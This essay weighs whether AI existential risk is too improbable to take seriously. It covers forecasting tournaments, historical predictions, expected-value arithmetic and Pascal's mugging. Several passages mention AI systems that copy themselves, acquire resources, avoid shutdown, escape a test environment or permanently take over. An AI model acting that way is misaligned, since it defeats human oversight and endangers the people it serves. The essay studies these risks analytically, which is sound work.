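It is less clear how much specialists' worry should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose specialists would be this worried about 50% of real dangers of this kind and 5% of false ones. Their worry is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so someone who started with an estimate of 0.1% should raise it to about 1%. If a sceptic thinks hype, shared sources and the appeal of a good story would produce the same worry about 25% of false dangers, the ratio is only 2 and the estimate should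 rise to about 0.2%. To justify no increase, the sceptic would have to think specialists become this worried about their own technology just as often when it is safe as when it isn't.

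## How well dismissals and alarms have predicted events

Nobody knows how often people ridicule warnings that later come true, so it is hard to say how reliable a sceptic's gut reaction is. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* proposes testing this reaction against historical examples. Its author expects that the reaction did pretty well overall, but that its failures will persuade many people to look harder at AI. The author says they have not yet thought very hard about the historical record.

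### What a fair test needs

Experts have scoffed at things that later happened, and prophets have predicted doomsdays that never came. Examples picked in hindsight don't show how often ridiculed warnings come true, because people could find many examples of both kinds whether the rate was one half or almost zero. A fair test would start with a complete set of warnings, such as every warning about a new technology that a particular newspaper printed in 1950. Researchers would sort the warnings by whether people ridiculed them, ideally without knowing the outcomes, and then count how many in each group came true and how many didn't.

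| | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| People ridiculed the warning | 3 | 97 |
| People took the warning seriously | 6 | 194 |

In this example, 97% of the warnings that people laughed at failed, but so did 97% of the warnings they took seriously. If you already know that most warnings fail, knowing that people laughed at one doesn't help you predict whether it will fail.

A list of failed warnings also has to be long to show that ridiculed warnings rarely come true. If a share *p* of them come true, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with reasonable confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 come true would therefore take about 300 warnings that all failed. For 1 in 1,000 it would take about 3,000, and for one in a million about 3 million. A historian might collect 300 cases, but nobody will collect 3 million, so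 a track record can't by itself show that a risk is improbable enough to ignore.

Old forecasts are often impossible to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from past forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. The attempt yielded little of value, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge.

Some successful warnings also look like false alarms. Countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the worst never happened, and a careless count would include the scientists' warnings among the failed predictions. Nobody would survive to record a correct warning of extinction, so it makes more sense to test the habit of dismissing ridiculous-sounding warnings on smaller dangers, where people live to see whether the warnings were right.

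### Famous mistakes on both sides

No one in the debate has pointed to a published test like this for the argument from ridiculousness. People cite anecdotes instead, some of which are instructive.

The absurdity heuristic clearly failed in the 1913 case against Lee de Forest, which Yudkowsky uses as an example. American prosecutors accused de Forest of misleading investors, partly by claiming that radio would soon carry speech across the Atlantic. Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris two years later.

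Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, and by the end of 1942 a team in Chicago had one running. Rutherford knew more about atoms than almost anyone, and he had a sensible reason for his view, since the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. But his reasoning applied only to the methods he knew, and the chain reaction was a new one.

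But De Forest's accusers and Rutherford were dismissing a technology rather than a danger. Their mistakes are evidence against saying "machines will never do that", but they provide little evidence about how often people wrongly dismiss a warning of disaster.

Alarmists have also made badly wrong predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 also failed. The blogger algon33 sets out the usual argument from such cases in *the doomers were right* (2025). People warned that television would destroy the ability to read, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, and Socrates thought books would harm people's memories. The world thrived anyway, the argument goes,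 so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. According to algon33, LeCun has made the comparison with coffee.

Some of those fears were well founded. Machines did put hand-loom weavers out of work, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. People who use the list are in effect arguing that society came through all right, which is different from saying the warnings were false.

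Scott Alexander has also criticised this use of history, and the argument seems to fail. One false alarm shows only that people sometimes worry about nothing. People also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, and a great many of them died. We can't draw conclusions about AI from either kind of example until we know which mistake is more common for dangers of this kind. The same objection applies to the Rutherford story, which shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible. Experts are also often right about this, as they were about perpetual motion machines.

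Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of technological apocalypses people have expected, and the similar ways the ideas spread, suggest a common social pattern. If so, some alarm about AI would probably exist even if AI were harmless, so the alarm is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Palladium also says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

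One commenter on the LessWrong post says that heuristics help people decide whether an argument deserves their attention, but once they have examined the details, the details should mostly *screen off* the heuristics, meaning that the heuristics add little further information. A doctor who has only heard a patient's cough may reason from how often coughs turn out to be serious, but that frequency is much less useful once she has a clear X-ray. The commenter says "mostly" because someone examining an argument may miss a mistake in it, and nobody has evidence about AI in 2100 that is as clear as an X-ray.

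### What AI researchers used to promise

A narrower version of the same complaint is that enthusiasts have repeatedly been wrong about AI. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original sources of many famous predictions. He concluded that the early hype was real but that people now exaggerate it.

Optimism about AI peaked from 1956 to 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved"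 within a generation.

Some of the best-known failed predictions about AI are disputed or were more qualified than they appear. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the same passage, however, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers.

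A survey from 1972 comes closer to a fair test, because it recorded the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists before anyone knew the answer. They said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

- 27% said within 20 years, and these people were wrong by 1992.
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and these people were wrong by 2022.
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

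Most of the specialists were too optimistic, but a large minority were not. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The survey didn't record how confident they were, so we can't tell whether the optimists were foolish or just guessing.

After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive soon. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. At a 1984 panel where the phrase "AI winter" first appeared, senior researchers were already warning about inflated expectations. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, so the joke that experts always say it is twenty years away doesn't fit those two decades.

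About 70% of the 65 forecasts the search found came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012, or the earliest AI scientists. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a narrow collection.

The critics' record is mixed too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which he thought computers couldn't have. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a far better case in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Muehlhauser found largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they replied.

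Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant that it was impossible with the programming techniques of the 1960s. Rutherford made a similar mistake. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. He said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. That fairly describes the neural networks that perform those tasks today.

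The history of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust confident dates for human-level AI. But the pioneers mostly promised that it would be wonderful, and they were wrong about how soon it would come. Their failures count much less against the claim that such machines would be dangerous, because hardly any of these forecasts addressed it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the nearest thing to a properly recorded set of forecasts on existential risk itself. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and explained them over four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

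The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The superforecasters' lower numbers offer very little support for the claim that AI risk is ridiculous. Sceptics often cite them, with some justification, since superforecasters have a record of accuracy and most people who talk about extinction don't. A commenter on the announcement used their separate estimates for each cause of extinction, which were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters therefore thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, and their estimate for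 AI was 3,800 times one in a million.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on either group. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). One commenter suspected that experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

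The wording of the questions may matter even more. When the researchers surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. If the effect applied fully to the forecasters, the tournament's numbers would be nearly useless. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it probably affected them less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that "less" could still mean a factor of a thousand. Another commenter thought people were reacting more to the examples of very unlikely events that came with the question than to the odds format. Nobody had tested the forecasters for this effect, so some of them may have said 1% only because it looks like a small number.

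*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and described teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames".

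### How the forecasters did on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

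| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

We can treat the two columns as rival theories of AI progress and compare them with Bayes' rule. Each of the four results was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely under the domain experts' theory. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they clearly weren't independent, because better language models raise many scores at once. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

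Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram. The experts' median forecast was $3.50, and the superforecasters' was also too low, but closer. Specialists seem to have expected rapid progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

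Another part of the scoring is more favourable to sceptics. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Predicting that little will happen works most of the time, but it would have failed badly on the AI questions, since even people who expected some progress expected too little.

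Progress within AI was uneven as well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when people expected AI to reach certain milestones with when it did. The milestones AI reached earlier than expected mostly involved language and code. It could write Python code for standard algorithms in 2021, against a forecast of 2026, and give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, four years early. But when Asterisk compiled the comparison, AI still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans or beat novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes' training, both of which forecasters had expected by about 2021. It was also late in beating the best human players at Angry Birds.

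### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI, this time with only 22 participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts, so that group doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

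The participants read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
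| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33, so the concerned group's odds went from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times. Even this change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

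The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent takeover in which AI systems kept a billion people alive and ran an enormous economy. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate therefore leaves out much of what worried people mean by AI existential risk.

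The two sides agreed more closely on some other forecasts than on their headline ones. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Over the next thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters. These included extinction, the death of half of humanity, and AI making people's lives so bad that average well-being fell below 4 out of 10.

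The two groups disagreed sharply about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics accepted that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, but expected it to take a few more centuries to displace them. Some argued that physical abilities would matter too, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

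This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These reference classes give very different priors, and eight weeks of discussion didn't settle which was right. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

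The sceptics said that demonstrations could change their minds, for example if an evaluation group found before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a small change given that this was one of the best questions 22 people could find in eight weeks. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether people on their own side had changed their minds by 2030. This is sensible if those people have noticed something new, but circular if they are all watching one another.

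In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a hack by two models that had escaped a test environment. The hack is closer than any exam score to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, but it falls well short of AI systems surviving on their own against human opposition.

None of these sceptics treated the risk as ridiculous. Many thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

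### Why faster progress doesn't prove greater danger

The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics and exams. That doesn't prove that sceptics have also underestimated how likely AI is to kill everyone, though people who worry about AI sometimes treat it as proof.

The figures from the 2023 study make this easy to see. Suppose that an AI catastrophe can happen only after somebody builds AI of the powerful kind the participants had in mind. Then

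chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is roughly a 90% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by a 0.13% risk if it does. The concerned group's 20% is roughly 88% × 23%. (These figures are approximate because one median can't strictly be divided by another.) If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, their estimate would rise only to 0.13%. Almost all the disagreement is about the risk if powerful AI arrives, where the two groups differ by a factor of about 170. The Olympiad result bears on that risk only indirectly.

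Faster-than-expected progress in AI bears a little on existential risk. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2080, there are fifty more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong, and less time to prepare. Sceptics who rely on the world changing slowly should also be less confident when AI has improved much faster than expected. But someone could equally argue that systems have become far more capable since 2022 without killing everyone, and that each harmless improvement is slight evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the danger would become apparent before AI became more capable than people, which the two sides also dispute.

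In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that he once thought people who devoted their careers to AI were making a pretty bad bet. They included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews now says the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined, but he doesn't say his mistake was failing to adopt their exact view of the dangers. The bet he describes was that AI would be a huge deal, which could happen without any catastrophe. Like any list of people who turned out to be right, his also leaves out those who bet a decade on some other technology and were wrong.

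In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were. A correlation in either direction would have been better evidence.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" will favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 9 to 1, but a "no" will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought "no" was much more likely. Neither result would be direct evidence of what such a machine would do to people.

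## When a low probability justifies ignoring a risk

Nobody has time to check every alarming claim, and no government can pay for research into all of them, so individuals and societies both have to ignore some risks without being sure they are imaginary. An individual can ignore a risk on a rough first impression because other people may look into it, but if a whole society ignores a risk, nobody is left to notice if that was a mistake.

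### Deciding what to read

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thinks many of his colleagues don't worry about AI existential risk because they have never spent time on the idea. He adds that they may be partly right not to. If 200 people a year each brought you a claim that took ten hours to check, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, about a working year. Krueger also mentions the danger of *privileging the hypothesis*, which means singling out one possibility for attention when no evidence yet favours it over thousands of others.

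So busy people filter claims with quick rules before reading anything. Krueger lists eight rules that the case for AI risk seems to fail:

- The people who worry are outsiders such as Elon Musk, not experts.
- Every new technology has had its doomsayers, and the world got better anyway.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from Hollywood, which picks premises because they are entertaining.
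- Nobody can test the claim, and untestable beliefs have a poor record.
- The claim is too extreme, and reality is usually more mundane.
- It doesn't fit a researcher's own experience of AI systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
- The danger is too far off for anyone to plan for it.

Krueger wrote these objections from the viewpoint of someone who barely knows the arguments, and he thinks many of them rest on misunderstandings. The one about outsiders is factually wrong, because Hinton and Bengio, both leading AI researchers, are worried. The one about doorknobs is much less convincing now that AI has reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

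A commenter who claimed to be among the field's more senior researchers complained that Krueger had deliberately written some of the rules as caricatures. Another agreed that the tone was mocking and thought both sides would come away feeling justified, since worriers would see bad objections and sceptics would see that better versions exist. A third replied that many people do hold the crude versions of these objections.

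One commenter found two separate ideas in the rule about testing. The first is that it is hard to do good work on a problem when you can't tell whether you are making progress, which kept the commenter out of AI safety for years. That is a sensible reason to choose another career, but it is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The second is that we should trust only claims that somebody has already verified, which fails whenever the test itself would be a disaster.

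Krueger thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect. He is unsure whether they have any duty to look into the matter if they have only seen a few headlines about Musk. That seems about right for an individual, but a researcher who skips the arguments hasn't learned anything about how large the risk is.

### What a first impression is worth after reading

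For someone who has read the arguments, the details should mostly screen off a first impression, as a clear X-ray screens off a cough. The screening is complete if

P(X | A and B) = P(X | A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the quality of the argument for it, and B is how strange it sounds. Suppose 10% of strange-sounding warnings and 50% of ordinary-sounding ones have good arguments. Warnings with good arguments come true 60% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, whether or not they sound strange. A reader accepts every good argument but may accept some bad ones too. The table shows how likely a warning is to come true if the reader accepts the argument for it.

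| Share of bad arguments the reader catches | Strange-sounding warning | Ordinary-sounding warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 31% |
| 80% | 23% | 50% |
| 99% | 55% | 59% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

If a reader judges every argument correctly, a warning's strangeness no longer matters once its argument has convinced them. But a strange warning that convinces a reader who misses a fifth of the bad arguments is still less than half as likely to come true as an ordinary warning that convinces the same reader.

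LessWrong commenters argued that the heuristics should no longer count once someone has examined the details. The author who invented Bob and Alice replied that they were overestimating the strength of the arguments and underestimating that of the heuristic. In terms of the table, the author thinks readers catch fewer bad arguments than they suppose.

Some of Krueger's rules should lose force faster than others as a reader learns the arguments for AI risk. "Nobody can explain how it would happen" is a guess about what those arguments contain, and anyone who has read Carlsmith's six premises no longer needs to guess. "Doomsayers have usually been wrong" is partly evidence about how often convincing arguments fail, so reading another convincing argument doesn't cancel it. One reader who already knew the case for AI risk well still found six of Krueger's eight rules compelling, all except the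 ones about outsiders and Hollywood.

### Expected deaths and what it costs to prevent them

Society has to decide how likely a risk is and what to do about it. The simplest way to estimate expected deaths is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes, since extinction would either happen and kill everyone or not happen at all. They leave out everybody who would have been born later.

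Preventing eight thousand expected deaths is worthwhile if it costs little, but probably not if it costs a trillion dollars. The threshold for ignoring a risk therefore depends on how much a given sum of money would reduce it. According to an online summary of her working paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years, and that spending $1 billion on safety would remove 1% of that risk, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On those assumptions, a $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. She estimates that the same $10,000 would save 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets.

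The next table is original arithmetic that keeps her assumption about the 1%.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Expected deaths | Living people saved by $10,000, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 40 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.8 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 0.0008 |

If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy bed nets. AI safety does better only if the chance is above roughly 0.3%, which is close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. But this assumes that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk, which is a guess. If it removed 10%, the break-even point would fall to 0.03%. Including future people matters even more. On Kosonen's figures, AI safety beats bed nets even at 0.1% if humanity lasts another 265 years.

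Spending to reduce a risk can be worthwhile even if one of the cheapest known ways of saving lives would save more people per dollar. At 0.1%, the billion dollars comes to $12,500 for each life saved, and rich countries often pay far more than that to prevent a death. The probability therefore has to be much lower to justify a society spending nothing than to justify a donor choosing another cause.

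### When a risk is worth investigating

Research into whether a danger is real can be worthwhile even when precautions against it aren't. Sandberg makes this point by comparing the uncertain asteroid with demon summoning. People would pay astronomers to study the asteroid because the answer would let them either stop worrying or start preparing. In his post on Practical Ethics, he proposes that the effort we put into checking a claim should grow with its prior probability, its importance if true, and the future effort that checking could save. He thinks existential risks are important enough to deserve some checking even when their prior probability would normally seem too low.

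An example shows how much the last part of his rule can matter. Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly. If it is, it will kill all 8 billion people unless society takes precautions, which cost $10 trillion and always work. Society will pay $1 million to prevent a death, so it counts extinction as a loss of $8,000 trillion.

1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $8 trillion, which is less than the $10 trillion cost of the precautions. Without more information, society should ignore the danger.
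2. A study that always gives the right answer would let society pay for precautions only if the technology is deadly. The expected cost of doing so is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion.
3. The study is therefore worth up to $7.99 trillion, even though ignoring the danger was the right choice without it.

No real study is that reliable. The table also includes a less reliable one, which flags half of deadly technologies and 1% of harmless ones as dangerous.

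| Chance that the technology is deadly | Value of a perfect study | Value of the weaker study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $7.99 trillion | about $3.9 trillion |
| One in a million | $7.99 billion | nothing |
| One in a quadrillion | $7.99 | nothing |

If the chance starts at one in a million, an alarm from the weaker study raises it only to about 1 in 20,000. Society still wouldn't pay for precautions, so the study can't change what anyone does. With these numbers, the weaker study is useful only if the chance starts at about 1 in 40,000 or higher, and the chance of summoning a demon is presumably well below that.

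A critic of AI safety research could therefore argue that it is too uninformative to be worth funding. The eight-week debate in 2023 offers some support, since answering even one of the best questions the participants found would have narrowed their disagreement only slightly. But the example treats research only as a way to estimate the size of a risk, whereas AI safety researchers also try to make AI safer. Sandberg thinks a bit of forethought can reduce future human-made risks far more easily than existing ones.

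### Pascal's mugging

A sceptic's best reason for distrusting these calculations is that they all multiply a probability by the size of a disaster, so a large enough disaster can make a risk seem worth attention however low its probability. If a one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion lives is too small to worry about, an advocate can count a trillion trillion future people as well and argue that the risk now deserves attention.

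*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to bring back far more money the next day. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magic powers from the "Seventh Dimension" and offers him extra days of happy life instead.

1. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes.
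2. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal.
3. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days.
4. The expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 days, for the price of one.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet.

Pascal had a better defence earlier in the conversation. When the mugger offered only money, Pascal thought there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, a bigger promise is never a better deal. Pascal loses this protection when he accepts the same probability for every promise, however large.

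*Tiny probabilities of great value* defines *fanaticism*, a term from decision theory, as the principle that for any probability *p* above zero and any finite benefit *u*, there is some larger benefit *U* such that a chance *p* of getting *U* is better than getting *u* for certain. A fanatic would give up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently better one, and would almost certainly end up with nothing.

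Pascal's mugging also works on people who care about existential risk. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger doesn't need to claim magical powers, because he can appeal to plausible facts about how long humanity could last and the tiny chance that any everyday action affects its future.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

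In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He says people who always maximise expected value will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and "on death's door".

Ignoring a risk because its probability is low requires a cut-off, and the proposals differ enormously. Kosonen lists several in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different figures. His cut-off is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's but still high enough to justify ignoring Bostrom's mugger.

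Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason than convenience for ignoring very improbable outcomes. The evidence about them is usually too coarse to give them a definite probability, which can sometimes justify rounding down to zero. A commenter on Kosonen's article recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without some rule for ignoring remote possibilities, the commenter might have tried hard not to move.

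The most serious problem with applying cut-offs to AI risk is that anyone can push a risk below the cut-off by describing it in more detail. Kosonen's example is an extinction between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. If a 10% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the roughly 650,000 hours left in this century, each hour has a chance of about 1 in 6.5 million. Buffon could ignore every one of those hours and so ignore a 10% risk, which Kosonen calls mad. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this dependence on how people describe the world is unavoidable for anyone who ignores improbable possibilities.

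Barrington also objects that people who ignore risks below a cut-off treat all such risks alike, however much they differ in probability. Under Buffon's cut-off, a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster would count as no worse than a 1 in 20 billion chance. Kosonen adds that having a free lottery ticket would be no better than having none.

She considers a more careful rule, *tail discounting*, which ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the unlikely extremes at either end. This stops people from dividing a risk into hourly risks that are each small enough to ignore. But it leads its followers to pay for things they could have kept for free. It also probably wouldn't justify ignoring extinction, because some futures, such as one full of suffering, are worse than extinction and likely enough to keep extinction out of the ignored extreme.

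No rule for ignoring low probabilities seems to avoid every problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that we have to choose between three kinds of unattractive view. On "reckless" views, a tiny chance of an enormous reward can outweigh everything else. On "timid" views, which include Monton's, we should sometimes turn down an enormously larger reward if it means even a slightly lower chance of success. The third kind ranks options inconsistently, so that we prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

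### Are estimates of AI risk small enough?

Most published estimates of AI risk are far above all these cut-offs. Even the sceptics in the 2023 debate gave a median of 0.12%, which is 12 times Buffon's figure. The notable exception is LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, which falls below Buffon's cut-off. It could still be far above Monton's, since even a one-in-a-million risk is 2 billion times his cut-off. Someone who wants to ignore AI risk on Monton's principle therefore has to defend both a very low estimate and a fairly high cut-off.

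The principle is a stronger objection to the claim that any one person should work on AI risk. By Kosonen's figures, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, far below the cut-offs of Buffon and Condorcet. She considers this the strongest of the arguments she examines.

Kosonen replies that if everyone reasoned this way, they could let a disaster happen that they would almost certainly have prevented by acting together. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and 100,000 countries and companies each own an interceptor with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Following Buffon, none of them would pay to launch. If they all launched, the chance of stopping the asteroid would be more than 99%. She thinks people should therefore consider what they can achieve as a group. A commenter on the summary of her paper was unconvinced and asked why anyone should base a decision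 on the group's chance of success when they can't control what the others do.

That is a fair question for a donor, but it matters much less to a government with billions of dollars to spend. On Kosonen's figures, each $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If further spending worked equally well, $10 billion would lower it by 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's cut-off.

Ordinary precautions raise the same difficulty. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that rejects the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. A defender of cut-offs can say that wearing a seat belt over a lifetime protects against a fairly large risk, even though the risk on each trip is tiny. But this defence adds small chances together, as Kosonen does for people working on AI risk.

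Pascal's mugging is a good objection to arguments about AI that rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, such as the claim that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving a trillion trillion future lives should override everything else. It is a poor objection to the claim that a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today justifies some research, because that claim is closer to the reasoning behind buying fire insurance.

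### "Nobody knows" and "it will be fine"

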